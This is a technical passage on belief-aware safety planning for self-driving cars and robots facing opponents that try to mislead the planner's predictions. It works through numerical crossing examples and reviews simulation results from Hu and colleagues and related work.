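Every action in the belief-space game can affect both the physical situation and the planner's later beliefs. An opponent that edges forward gets closer to the planner's path but also reveals something about its intentions. If it holds back instead, it falls further behind but may lead the planner to commit. The opponent may therefore accept a worse position now to create a belief that it can exploit later.

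The planner's own action does not appear in the belief update, so the planner can change its belief only indirectly, by moving in a way that changes which responses are useful to the opponent. In the encounter described earlier, the car steered left and the person moved to block it, in a direction that a Segway cannot travel. By the earlier formula, each observation of movement at 2 metres per second in that direction multiplies the odds of "Segway" by exp(−16/σ²). If σ is 2 metres per second, one observation reduces the probability of a Segway from 50% to about 2%. With a threshold of 5%, the prediction then excludes the Segway's actions, and the stretch that the car must avoid one second ahead shrinks from 10 metres to 4.

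A move like this tests the opponent if it forces a choice between revealing itself and letting the planner through. The equation has no separate reward for information, so the planner has reason to test the opponent only when the result improves the planner's worst-case outcome.

### The crossing with a 5% threshold

In the half-second crossing, the planner approached a 5-metre conflict zone at 10 metres per second and needed 10 metres to stop. Suppose it now uses a threshold of 0.05, and the opponent makes one of four moves every half second, with these invented probabilities:

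| Opponent's move | Probability, if yielding | Probability, if turning | Effect on the odds of turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly yields | 0.60 | 0.15 | divides them by 4 |
| Moves ambiguously | 0.30 | 0.30 | none |
| Creeps forward | 0.10 | 0.30 | multiplies them by 3 |
| Turns outright | 0 | 0.25 | makes turning certain |

The first three moves are consistent with both types of driver, so they are always admissible. Only a turning driver turns outright, so an outright turn is admissible only while the probability of a turning driver is at least 0.05. An opponent that starts to turn reaches the zone within half a second.

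The planner again starts with a 0.30 probability that the opponent will turn. The table shows two more runs of the crossing, assuming that the planner holds its speed.

| Time (s) | Distance to zone (m) | Second run: latest move | Probability of turning | Third run: latest move | Probability of turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 30 | none yet | 0.30 | none yet | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 25 | clearly yields | 0.097 | clearly yields | 0.097 |
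| 1.0 | 20 | clearly yields | 0.026 | clearly yields | 0.026 |
| 1.5 | 15 | clearly yields | 0.0067 | clearly yields | 0.0067 |
| 2.0 | 10 | moves ambiguously | 0.0067 | clearly yields | 0.0017 |
| 2.5 | 5 | creeps | 0.020 | creeps | 0.0050 |
| 3.0 | 0 | creeps | 0.057 | creeps | 0.015 |

In the second run, the probability of turning is 0.0067 at 10 metres, the last point where the planner can stop. A threshold planner no longer guards against a turn, so it proceeds. The opponent then creeps twice, which raises the probability to 0.057 and makes turning admissible again just as the car enters the zone. The opponent can now cause a collision without ever having broken the inference assumption.

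A belief-aware planner detects this danger by working backwards from the zone. A probability of 0.05 corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0526, so the odds of turning must be below 0.0526 when the car enters the zone. At 5 metres, the opponent has time for one creep before the car enters, which would triple the odds, so they must be below about 0.0175. At 10 metres, it has time for two creeps, and the limit is 0.0526/9, or about 0.0058. The odds in the second run are 0.0067, which is above this limit, so the planner brakes and stops at the edge.

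In the third run, four clear moves lower the odds to 0.0017. Two creeps would raise the probability of turning to only 0.015, so the belief-aware planner goes.

The two planners differ when the probability of turning at 10 metres is between about 0.6% and 5%. In that range, the threshold planner goes, and an opponent can hit it after at most two creeps. The belief-aware planner stops, even though the driver is at least 95% likely to yield.

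If time matters too, the belief-aware planner can often avoid stopping by slowing down earlier. In the second run, suppose it brakes fully for half a second, starting 15 metres from the zone, and then holds 7.5 metres per second. At 2.5 seconds it is 6.9 metres from the zone and needs only 5.6 metres to stop, so it can still stop after one more observation. If the opponent clearly yields this time, the odds fall to 0.0017 and the planner can go. If the planner can accelerate as hard as it can brake, it leaves the zone only a quarter of a second later than it would have at full speed. The opponent still has time for at most two creeps, so the limit on the odds does not change.

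Going in the third run is safe only under the inference assumption. The opponent could physically turn outright when the planner is at 10 metres, but the analysis excludes that move on the assumption that a turning driver would have given more sign of it first. If the planner's probabilities are accurate, about one in 600 drivers who behave like this is the turning type, and the planner has no safe response to one who turns straight away.

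### Solving the game

When the joint state has only a few numbers, a computer can solve the equation to high accuracy on a grid. It divides the range of each number into steps, stores a value for every combination, and recalculates the values until they stop changing. Hu and colleagues did this for a simplified road crossing whose state had five numbers. Three described the car, one gave the position of a person who could move only along a line, and one was the belief.

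The grid soon becomes too large. With 50 steps per number, a grid for five numbers has about 310 million entries, and one for eight has about 39 trillion. Hu puts the practical limit at seven numbers. The full road crossing has 18, because the planner is also unsure which of nine places the person is heading for. The intersection example that uses Motion Transformer has 200. Eight describe the cars, and the other 192 give an acceleration, a steering angle and a probability for each of the 64 predicted trajectories.

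For these larger problems, Hu and colleagues used a form of adversarial reinforcement learning, in which two policies improve by playing against each other. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac developed the method in *ISAACS* (2022) to bring worst-case safety analysis to systems too complex for exact methods. Neural networks replace the grid. One chooses the planner's actions, another chooses the opponent's, and a third, called the critic, estimates the value of each state.

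According to a conference poster by Hsu and colleagues, the computer simulates many games and trains all three networks together on the records, using the Isaacs equation as the standard for the critic. It also matches different versions of the policies against each other and keeps a leaderboard.

*Deception Game* adds the predictor to this loop. At every simulated step, the predictor updates the belief from the latest observations, and the new belief determines which actions are admissible. If the opponent's network chooses an action outside that set, the simulator replaces it with one inside. The two networks therefore need no formula for how the predictor works. The opponent's network can learn by trial and error which admissible movements shift the predictions in its favour, and the planner's network can learn to prepare for them.

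Training for the intersection was unstable without an extra first stage, in which Hu and colleagues taught the planner to stay on the road and reach its target while ignoring collisions with the other car. They then trained it against an opponent, from random starting positions. They also split the critic into two parts. One scored the danger of leaving the road, and the other could only add to that score, because a car that has left the road has failed regardless of where the other car is.

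### What the approximation loses

The guarantee applies to the true solution of the equation, which these networks only estimate, so it does not extend to them. If a network gives a value of 0.1 to a state whose true value is −0.1, the planner may enter a state from which it cannot avoid failure.

The training also uses a slightly different equation, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *MAGICS* (2024), a later training method for the same kind of safety game, interprets this as a probability of 1 − γ at each step that the game ends immediately in a loss of safety. If γ were 0.99, only about 37% of games would last 100 steps, so distant events would count for less than they should. As γ approaches 1, the equation approaches the original.

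The belief-space equation also assumes that the joint state contains everything needed to calculate the next one. A neural predictor can violate this assumption. Motion Transformer's next output depends on the past 1.1 seconds, so two encounters with the same joint state can lead to different beliefs at the next step. Training can still work despite this.

Later work recovers some of the lost assurance. *From Gambits to Assurances* (Hu, 2025) reports that training the two sides without accounting for how they affect each other can cause severe oscillations, so that neither learns a useful policy. *MAGICS* accounts for that interaction and proves that training converges locally, so it settles if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, although the resulting policy may still be unsafe.

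Hsu and colleagues have the car check each action before carrying it out on the road. The car simulates its learned fallback policy from the state that would follow the action, draws a region around the simulated path to allow for disturbances, and checks that region for collisions. A similar check for a belief-aware planner would probably also have to limit how far the predictor's output could change, which is much harder when the predictor is a large neural network.

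Hu uses the learned value in a safety filter. The filter allows the ordinary planner's action if the next joint state has an estimated value of at least δ, and otherwise switches to the learned safety policy. Setting δ above zero leaves some room for errors in the estimate.

To certify the filter, Hu samples N starting states with estimated values of at least δ, simulates an encounter from each, and counts the failures, k. He can then claim that the failure rate is at most p, with confidence 1 − β, if

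Σ (N choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, adding the terms from i = 0 to i = k

The left-hand side is the probability that a filter with a failure rate of p would fail k times or fewer. Hu used 20,000 encounters and a β of one in 100,000. Even with no failures, those settings would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.06%.

This certificate also covers only the opponent policy used in the simulations. Hu trained that opponent to cause failures and expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures than it did, but the certificate does not rule out a more damaging strategy. The belief-space guarantee would have covered every opponent strategy that uses only admissible actions.

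### Dual control without a hostile opponent

Modern dual-control planners track the same joint state but make a different assumption about the other person. The planner that Hu and Fisac formulated in 2022 aims to satisfy

V(x, b) = min over u of { cost of u in state x + average of V(next x, next b) }

V is now a cost, which the planner averages over its belief and over the actions predicted by a model of human behavior. In this model, people are exponentially more likely to choose an action the better it serves their goals, such as staying in the left lane, but they don't try to mislead the robot.

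Such a planner probes only as far as it expects the benefit of the information to outweigh the drawbacks of probing. Some other dual-control methods add a separate reward for information, and their designers must choose its weight. Hu and Fisac avoid that choice by approximating the equation directly. Their planner considers a tree of possible futures, accounting for learning in the first few steps and only using what the robot has learned in the later ones. How much a probe reveals depends on the person. In one of their highway scenes, the robot learns less about a driver who prefers the left lane, because the robot's movements influence that driver less.

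In the second run of the crossing, the planner averages over what the driver might do. A driver of the turning type has a 25% chance of turning in each half second, so the chance of a turn at one of the three moments from 10 metres onwards is about 58%. The chance that the driver is of that type is 0.67%, so the overall risk of going is about 0.4%. A planner that minimises expected cost would weigh this risk against the delay from stopping. But if the opponent always creeps twice and then turns, the risk of going is 100%.

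Some planners use the belief to drive efficiently but keep it out of the safety guarantee. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) combines a planner with a shield, a safety filter that guards against every action the human could take. The planner accounts for how its belief may change and when the shield might step in, so that it can avoid situations that would trigger an emergency manoeuvre. A deceptive driver can still make the car slow or jerky, but cannot weaken the shield by manipulating the belief. The drawback is that the shield never becomes less restrictive as the car learns about the driver.

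Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023) added active probing to this design in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*. According to a comparison in *Deception Game*, their method has a lasting safety guarantee and computes its policy entirely while driving. It also allows for characteristics that vary continuously, whereas the belief-aware planner needs a finite list of types and has to do its heavy computation beforehand.

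Work on safe dual control in 2025 and 2026 has also dealt with unknown physical constants. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) consider a drone whose aerodynamic drag is unknown. The drone first computes a backup path that is safe for every value the drag could have. It then generates detours that would reveal more about the drag and rejoin the backup path. It discards any detour that it cannot prove safe or that would put the mission over a set budget.

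The drone scores each remaining detour by how much it should narrow the range of possible values, with a penalty for taking longer:

score = e^(−λ × duration) × reduction in the width of the range

With λ at 0.1 per second, a 2-second detour that narrows the range by 0.20 scores 0.16, and a 5-second detour that narrows it by 0.25 scores 0.15, so the drone takes the shorter one. If no detour qualifies, the drone stays on the backup path.

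*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a racing car whose tyre grip on the road is unknown. The car has no ready-made backup policy, so the planner checks safety by simulating many possible friction values and accepts a small, preset probability of failure.

In both papers, the range of possible values always contains the true value and can only narrow, so a safe plan stays safe, as it does when forecasts only shrink. This works because drag and friction are constant and do not depend on the vehicle's belief. But the probability that a driver will turn can fall to 0.0067 and then rise again at a time the driver chooses.

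## Tests against deceptive opponents, and when the inference assumption fails

Hu and colleagues tested the belief-aware planner in simulations of three scenes: a simplified road crossing that can be solved to high accuracy on a grid, the full road crossing, and the intersection with Motion Transformer. In each scene the planner had to reach its target without hitting anyone or leaving the road.

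### The crossing on a grid

In the simplified crossing, a person moves along a line across the road, on foot or on a Segway. Hu and colleagues ran each of four planners through the same 1,000 trials, which varied the starting positions, the planner's initial belief and the person's real type. The threshold for guarding against a type was a probability of 20%. They then repeated the trials with a person who broke the inference assumption by also using the actions of types with a probability as low as 5%.

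| Planner | Failures, assumption holds | Average time | Failures, assumption broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-likely-type | 11.0% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Threshold | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Worst-case | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Belief-aware | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

While the assumption held, the belief-aware planner never failed, and it took only a quarter of a second longer than the most-likely-type planner. The worst-case planner also never failed, but it took a second and a half longer than that. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. But the theory already rules out failure from inside the safe set, so this result mainly confirms that the computed solution matches the theory.

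The threshold planner was slower and less safe than the belief-aware planner. This is consistent with its use of a fixed set of types throughout each plan. It loses time while the set contains both types and risks a collision once it has dropped one.

When the person broke the assumption, the belief-aware planner lost most of its safety advantage. It failed in 33 trials and the threshold planner failed in 37, a difference too small to rank them. The worst-case planner still did not fail, because it does not use the assumption.

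### An opponent that exploits beliefs

In the full crossing, the person can move in two dimensions and may be heading for any of nine places. The joint state is too large for a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained all four planners by reinforcement learning. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of planner and person and stopped each trial after 10 seconds.

The tests used four kinds of simulated people. The first walked to a randomly chosen place, with some random error. The second was an adversary that tried to cause a failure but ignored the planner's belief. The third was an adversary that received the belief as an input, and the simulator corrected any movement that would have broken the inference assumption. The fourth used the same policy as the third, without the correction.

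The table gives the failure rate, with the share of trials that ran out of time in brackets.

| Person | Most-likely-type | Threshold | Worst-case | Belief-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to a destination | 10.3% (0%) | 6.0% (8.5%) | 5.2% (49.3%) | 0.5% (0.2%) |
| Adversary that ignores beliefs | 5.2% (0%) | 1.5% (0.8%) | 7.4% (73.8%) | 1.0% (0.5%) |
| Adversary that exploits beliefs, assumption holds | 40.7% (0%) | 31.2% (8.3%) | 22.3% (62.3%) | 5.7% (0.2%) |
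| Adversary that exploits beliefs, assumption may fail | 62.5% (0%) | 51.3% (2.3%) | 8.1% (76.3%) | 36.4% (0%) |

The second and third rows give the most important comparison. The most-likely-type planner failed in 5.2% of trials against an adversary that ignored the planner's belief and in 40.7% against one that exploited it. For the belief-aware planner, the rates were 1.0% and 5.7%. With 1,000 trials, chance would move the 40.7% and 5.7% figures by only about 3 and 1.5 percentage points, so it does not explain the gap between the planners in this simulation. The threshold planner did little better than the most-likely-type planner, even though it kept every plausible type in its plan. An opponent therefore gains almost as much by steering the belief below a threshold as by steering it past 50%.

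The belief-aware planner's failure rate rose nearly sixfold between the two adversaries, compared with about eightfold for the most-likely-type planner. The belief-aware planner did better mostly because its failure rate was much lower to begin with.

The two adversaries differed in their training as well as in their access to the belief. Hu and colleagues trained the one that ignored beliefs against a worst-case planner, and the one that exploited them against the belief-aware planner. The first seems to have been a weak opponent for a planner that drives boldly, since the most-likely-type planner failed twice as often with ordinary pedestrians as with that adversary. It may have learned tactics that work only on a car that hesitates. With ordinary pedestrians as the baseline, exploiting the belief raised the most-likely-type planner's failure rate fourfold, from 10.3% to 40.7%.

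Neither adversary trained against the most-likely-type planner or the threshold planner. An opponent that did could probably make either planner fail more often, so 40.7% and 31.2% are better read as lower limits on the failure rates a deceptive opponent can cause. The same caution applies to the 5.7%, which comes from one opponent that the training happened to produce.

### The intersection with a neural predictor

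The third study is the closest test of the claim that frequent replanning is not enough. Hu and colleagues trained Motion Transformer on the whole Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, and then took an intersection from it for the test. They compared the belief-aware planner with a worst-case planner, which guarded against everything the other car could physically do, and with a replanner, which fed a new forecast to a standard trajectory optimiser at every step.

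The published examples include three encounters with the trained opponent and one with a car that replayed its recorded path.

| Encounter | Belief-aware | Worst-case | Replanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent suddenly turns left | crosses safely | crosses safely, with sharper manoeuvres | collides |
| Opponent turns left after a forecast that it would yield | crosses safely | leaves the road | collides |
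| Opponent merges into the planner's path | lets it go, then arrives safely | leaves the road | collides |
| Other car replays its recorded path | crosses safely | crosses safely | crosses safely |

In the first encounter, the forecasts included the left turn after 0.3 seconds, and the belief-aware planner kept its speed down. At 1.5 seconds the opponent slowed to try to block the way, and the planner had enough room to pass. The replanner received forecasts from the same predictor, but nothing in its calculation favored keeping that room.

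The replanner failed every test against the trained opponent, but it crossed without trouble against the replayed car and stayed closer than the other two planners to the real self-driving car's path. A developer who tested only on recorded traffic would have missed this weakness and might have preferred the replanner. A replayed car cannot exploit a forecast, because nothing the planner does affects its movements.

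These results are much weaker statistically than those from the road crossing. They come from a few starting positions at one intersection, with a target and failure region that Hu and colleagues drew by hand, so they give no failure rate. The replanner also used an optimiser where the belief-aware planner used a trained network, and it had no training against a hostile driver, so the encounters don't show how much of the difference came from including the belief in the state. The road crossing is better evidence on that point because all four of its planners had similar training.

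Hu and colleagues also ran four examples with a third vehicle on the road. The belief-aware planner treated the nearest car as the opponent, and the other car followed Motion Transformer's most likely prediction. The planner arrived safely in these examples, but they don't test two drivers who mislead it together, or a distant car that becomes dangerous while the planner is responding to a near one.

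### When the person breaks the assumption

The last row of the road-crossing results covers trials in which the simulator no longer corrected the person's movements. The belief-aware planner's failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4%. The worst-case planner failed in 8.1% of trials, and only in this case, out of four, did it fail less often than the belief-aware planner.

In the earlier half-second crossing, the belief-aware planner drove on after four clear signs of yielding and had no safe response to a driver who then immediately turned. An opponent that can break the inference assumption can create this situation by behaving like a harmless type until the planner has committed, then switching without any transition.

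The damage from violating the assumption depends on how large the violation is. In the grid version, the person who broke the assumption still had to choose actions that had at least a 5% probability under some type, and the failure rate was 3.3%. The full crossing had no such lower limit. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the grid version also had a nearly exact solution and a person who could move only along a line. Still, they suggest that designers should consider how badly the assumption can fail as well as how often.

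The worst-case planner failed less often but left 84.4% of the trials uncompleted. Out of 1,000 trials, it crossed in 156, failed in 81 and was still waiting after 10 seconds in the other 763. The belief-aware planner crossed in 636 and failed in 364. Both planners failed roughly once for every two successful crossings, but the worst-case planner was clearly safer for the person in the road because it hit no one while it waited. Hu raised the same difficulty in 2025 with a car that avoids a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, but only because it always stops and waits for the cyclist to move.

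Even when the assumption did not hold, the belief-aware planner failed less often than the threshold planner (51.3%) or the most-likely-type planner (62.5%). In this simulation, it is therefore a better choice than either, whether or not the assumption holds. The choice between it and a worst-case planner depends on how much the designers trust the belief update.

Hu and colleagues also describe an encounter in which the planner started with a badly wrong belief. It gave a 92% probability to one of the person's nine possible destinations, which did not involve crossing the road, and 1% to each of the other eight. With a threshold of 5%, it initially guarded against only the first. The person then started to cross, and the planner's belief gradually shifted towards a destination on the far side. At 6 seconds, when the planner had provisionally dropped every destination on the near side, the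 person abruptly turned back towards one of them, which broke the inference assumption. The belief update soon restored that destination and a neighbouring one, and the car drove cautiously and passed safely.

From the same start, the most-likely-type planner collided after 6.2 seconds and the threshold planner after 6.7. The worst-case planner stopped when the person moved to the middle of the road and did not get past within 10 seconds. The threshold planner was at a disadvantage because this version never restored the destinations it had ruled out at the start. A version that reconsidered them at each replan might have done better.

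One safe encounter is weak evidence that the belief-aware planner copes with a broken assumption, because a planner that fails in 36.4% of such encounters still has about a 64% chance of getting through any one of them. In this example, the car recovered because the person switched early enough for the planner to update its belief while the car still had room to respond. An opponent who timed the switch more carefully would have waited until the car no longer had that room.

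### Why a learned worst-case planner still fails

In theory, a worst-case planner that starts inside its safe set never fails, as long as the opponent stays within its physical limits. On the grid, it did not fail in 2,000 trials. In the full crossing, the planner of the same name failed in 5.2% to 22.3% of trials, depending on the person.

Part of the difference may come from where the trials began. The guarantee covers only the safe set, which may be small for a planner that allows for a Segway at 8 metres per second. If a trial starts with the car moving fast and close to the person, there may be no action that is safe against everything the person might do, and even a perfect worst-case planner could fail. The belief-aware planner would have a safe strategy from more of these states, as long as the inference assumption held. At the intersection, according to Hu and colleagues, the road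 boundaries and the car's limited manoeuvrability left the worst-case planner with no feasible action in two encounters, and it drove off the road.

The rest comes from the learning, because reinforcement learning prepares the planner for the attacks that its training opponent discovers, and a neural network has to generalise from those to all others. "Worst-case" therefore describes the aim of the training, which the planner has not achieved. The worst-case planner failed in 7.4% of trials against an adversary trained in the same way as its own training opponent, and in 22.3% against the adversary trained against the belief-aware planner.

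The results also show that the opponents were imperfect. When Hu and colleagues stopped correcting the movements of the adversary that exploited beliefs, the worst-case planner's failure rate fell from 22.3% to 8.1%. In an exact solution of the game, extra freedom could never make an opponent less dangerous, because it could still make the same moves as before. The learned adversary probably did worse because it had trained with the correction in place and had not learned to move without it. The failure rates in the table therefore apply to particular pairs of trained policies, not to the worst possible opponent.

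Training the same method again can also give a different policy. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used each of five methods five times to train four-legged robots for a one-on-one contest. One method, which ended a training game as soon as the robot broke a safety rule, kept the robot safe in 69.7% of games on average, with a standard deviation of 18.5 percentage points between training runs. The road-crossing failure rates come without a measure of this variation, so a difference of a few percentage points between two planners might disappear after retraining. The difference between 40.7% and 5.7% is harder to attribute to an unlucky training run.

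Hu accepts that neural safety policies are black boxes and that designing guarantees into them is inherently difficult. He argues that robots should instead check these policies during operation. In 2026 he attempted another option, which is to measure how often a finished policy fails and certify the result.

### Certifying the belief-aware filter

For the certificate, Hu returned to the full road crossing and used the learned belief-aware policy as a safety filter. Before describing the certificate, he reports that the filter was safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials against an adversary, compared with 77.7% for a filter based only on the physical state.

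These two figures are the 2023 results restated, not a replication. They equal 100% minus the 5.7% and 22.3% in the earlier table, and Hu refers readers to the 2023 paper for the training details. The reported completion rates, 99.8% and 37.6%, also match the earlier trials to within a tenth of a percentage point if only running out of time counts as not completing. On that definition, a trial that ends in a collision counts as completed, so 99.8% is not the share of trials in which the car crossed safely, which was 94.1% in the 2023 results.

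The new evidence comes from a much larger set of 20,000 simulations. Hu drew starting states to which the learned value function gave at least 0.1, simulated 10 seconds from each, and counted 438 failures, or 2.19%. This result certified, with 99.999% confidence, that at least 97.34% of encounters drawn the same way would be safe. He calls this the direct method.

Hu also recorded whether the person's actions stayed within the admissible set, as the inference assumption requires. The assumption failed in 475 of the 20,000 encounters, and 338 of those (71%) ended in a safety failure, compared with 100 of the 19,525 encounters (about 0.5%) in which it held.

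Designers can improve the direct method's certificate by requiring a higher starting value. Raising the minimum from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified rate to 98.7%. But a higher minimum also shrinks the permitted region everywhere, including where the belief update and the filter work well.

Hu's alternative is the Joint Inference-Safety Test, or JIST, which excludes the states from which the belief update is likely to go wrong. He trained a classifier on a million simulated encounters to predict, from the starting state alone, whether the person would keep to the admissible actions throughout. On 200,000 further examples, it rejected 4.67% of the states and was wrong in 0.92% of cases. Hu then drew 20,000 starting states that the classifier accepted and that had a value of at least 0.1. From these, 107 encounters failed, and the certified safe rate rose to 99.21%.

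The classifier's 0.92% error rate still matters because the inference assumption failed in only about 2.4% of encounters to begin with. In 101 of the 107 remaining failures, the classifier had accepted a state from which the assumption then failed. Failures in which the assumption had held fell from 100 to 6, although the classifier was not meant to detect them. Hu does not discuss this drop. The classifier seems to also reject states that are difficult for other reasons, so the improvement is not entirely due to better detection of when the belief can be trusted.

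### The cost of rejecting an encounter

The 99.21% applies only to encounters the system accepts. When it rejects one, the car hands control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious filter, if it has one certified for that state. Neither outcome counts towards the certificate.

As a rough estimate, the direct method would fail in about 22 of 1,000 encounters at the observed rate. JIST would reject about 47 and fail in about 5 of the remaining 953, but the rejected encounters could also fail under the human driver or the backup filter. JIST leads to fewer failures overall if fewer than about 17 of those 47 fail. That is a wide margin, but the person is hardest to read in these encounters, and a driverless car has no human driver to take over.

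To reach the same certified rate, the direct method would have to reject many more encounters, because it can only raise the minimum value for all states alike. Hu found this consistently across several settings. When he held the minimum value fixed instead, JIST certified a rate one to two percentage points higher than the direct method at low and moderate settings.

The basic system makes this check once, at the start of an encounter. Hu notes that it could repeat the check during the encounter, which would be necessary for encounters longer than the 10 seconds he simulated. A rejection partway through an encounter helps only if the backup can still act.

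### What the certificate holds fixed

The certificate covers only the opponent policy in Hu's simulations. The classifier, which predicts when that deceptive opponent will move unexpectedly, also learned only from encounters with it. A different opponent might violate the inference assumption from states where this one never did, and the classifier would still predict that the assumption holds there.

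The 2023 results suggest how much this could matter. In the same road crossing, the belief-aware planner failed in 36.4% of trials against a person whose movements the simulator did not correct. Hu's certificate bounds his filter's failure rate at 2.66% without the classifier and 0.79% with it. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the starting states and the way of using the policy were different. But the opponent in the certification runs broke the assumption in only about one encounter in 42, so the certificate does not bound the failure rate against an opponent that breaks it whenever doing so helps.

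The certificate also assumes, as Hu states, that the actions of the planner and the opponent do not change the distribution of encounters. Within a single simulation, the person does respond to the car, since the policy's inputs include the car's position and belief. But the policy itself and the mixture of situations it leads to stay fixed. If a certified filter made real cars drive more boldly, pedestrians might behave differently, and the encounters would no longer resemble the 20,000 that the certificate is based on.

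This makes the certificate depend on a fixed prediction again. The belief-aware planner revises its forecast of one person during an encounter and plans for those revisions, but the certificate relies on a forecast of how people in general will behave and assumes that nothing after deployment can change it. An opponent can exploit this, as it can any conformal margin, by behaving differently once the system is in use. Hu acknowledges that the guarantee may not hold if the filter substantially changes how people behave, and suggests combining it with methods that recalibrate as behaviour shifts, including those of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues and of Binny and Dixit.

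He also proposes a layered design, in which the robot goes back to a worst-case filter whenever its inference is poor. This would work well when a sensor degrades or a person is merely confusing. It would help less against an opponent who gives clear and consistent evidence for the wrong type, because the inference would appear to be working at its best until it failed.

### Other groups, hardware and real people

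The belief-aware planner does not seem to have been tested against a real person or on a physical robot in any published trial. The closest outside test is a simulation by Pandya, Liu and Andrea Bajcsy, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Their 2024 paper, *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, used the belief-aware method as a baseline for their own planner, SLIDE.

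In the simulation, a robot arm and a human arm reach for objects on a table that holds two mugs and two bottles. Neither is given the other's goal. The simulated person watches the robot and switches to the other kind of object if the robot seems to be reaching for the same kind. A trial counts as incomplete if the robot has not reached an object within 15 seconds. Unlike the belief-aware baseline, SLIDE makes forecasts that depend on the robot's own plan, so the robot can choose an object in order to move the person out of its way.

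| Planner, 1,000 trials each | Collisions | Completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Worst-case | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Belief-aware | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

The belief-aware planner had almost no advantage over the worst-case planner here. Their collision rates differed by one trial in 1,000, and their average times by a tenth of a second. The worst-case planner did not freeze, perhaps because the robot arm was stronger than the human arm and had four objects to choose from, so it usually had a safe option. The large gains in the road crossing may therefore be typical of tight spaces where one person can block the only way through, rather than of interactions with people in general.

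The person in this comparison was accommodating and not deceptive. Pandya and colleagues also tested SLIDE with two people unlike those in its predictor's training data. With a stubborn person who never changed objects, the collision rate was 1.8%, about the same as before. With one who always went for the object that the robot seemed to want, it doubled to 3.8%. They explain that this person sometimes did the opposite of what the training data had shown, which the inference assumption does not cover. Violating the assumption again led to more collisions, though the rate was far below the 36.4% in the road crossing. This person was reacting to the robot's apparent goal and did not try to manipulate the robot's belief. They did not run the belief-aware baseline in these extra tests. Like Hu, Pandya and colleagues suggest that a robot could switch to the worst-case planner when its predictions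 turn out to be poor.

Wu and colleagues, including Hu, ran the trials that come closest to testing the approach against a real person. A four-legged robot about the size of a dog played a touchdown game with a person on a small field. The attacker had to reach a line before time ran out, and the defender had to prevent it. The robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or initiated a collision. It used a learned worst-case safety filter with no belief about the person, so the trials test one component of the approach but not belief-awareness.

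The robot played ten rounds in each role. As attacker, it scored in seven rounds and broke no safety rule in eight. As defender, it stopped the person from scoring in seven rounds and broke no safety rule in nine. The person moved quickly, with peak speeds averaging more than 2 metres per second in both roles, and used tactics the robot had not encountered in training. Eight safe rounds out of ten are consistent with a true safe rate of about 44% to 97%. The trials therefore show that a learned filter can work against a determined human opponent, but there were too few to show how reliably.

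In simulation, where Wu and colleagues could play tens of thousands of games, the same approach kept the robot safe in 90.0% of games when both sides had the same task and in 87.9% when one attacked and the other defended. A learned worst-case filter again fell well short of the guarantee an exact one would give. But the filter did not make the robot overly cautious, and the robot won about three-quarters of its games in both versions, more than any of the eight alternatives.

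Wu and colleagues attribute this to the order of training. They trained the safety filter first and then trained the robot with the filter in place, so the robot learned tactics that seldom triggered an override. They also added the filter to robots that had trained without it. In the game where both sides had the same task, this made those robots up to 22.4 percentage points safer, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far behind. In the game with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter late cut one method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. The worst-case planner in the road crossing had no separate driving policy that could adapt to it. Some of its waiting may therefore come from how Hu and colleagues built it, in which case the comparison overstates how much a planner loses by ignoring its belief.

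## When the other agent is learning too

The simulated opponents in these tests had finished learning, but a commuter who meets the same self-driving cars every morning keeps learning about them.

### What the planner would have to model

The guarantee for the belief-aware planner already covers an opponent that knows the planner's software, so learning about the planner cannot defeat it directly. But learning can make the inference assumption false. In the third run of the half-second crossing, four clear signs of yielding lowered the planner's probability of a turn from 30% to about 0.17%. Suppose turning drivers discover that four such signs make the car go, and begin to give them as often as yielding drivers do. The signs then carry no information, so the true probability of a turn stays at 30% after four signs, while the planner's estimate still falls to about 0.17%.

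To anticipate such a change, the planner needs a model of what the opponent has learned. Let m be the opponent's picture of the planner, such as an estimate of how readily it brakes. If o is what the opponent observes and L is the rule by which it learns, then

mₙ₊₁ = L(mₙ, oₙ₊₁)

and the joint state grows from (x, b) to (x, b, m). The planner can read b from its own memory, but m is in someone else's head. It has to infer m from behaviour, as it infers the opponent's type, so b must also cover the possible values of m.

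Suppose the commuter noses out into the intersection once she thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the car will brake for her. So far, she has seen one car brake in three encounters. If she then watches cars brake for two other drivers, her count becomes three in five and she starts nosing out. If she had started with a count of 10 in 30, she would have needed to see 20 more cars brake before nosing out.

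Predicting this change would require knowing what she observes (including encounters between other people), how she turns those observations into an estimate, and how quickly the estimate changes. It would also require knowing what she wants, since a driver in less of a hurry might wait until she was 90% sure, and what she thinks the planner believes about her. If she thinks the car has already recognised her as someone who noses out, she may expect it to brake sooner.

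### Planning through other people's reactions

A simpler approach leaves out m and models only how the other person will react, as plan-conditioned prediction does. The planner chooses its action u to minimise

C(u, a*(u))

where a*(u) is the response it expects to u. Sadigh and colleagues planned through people's responses in their 2016 paper *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*.

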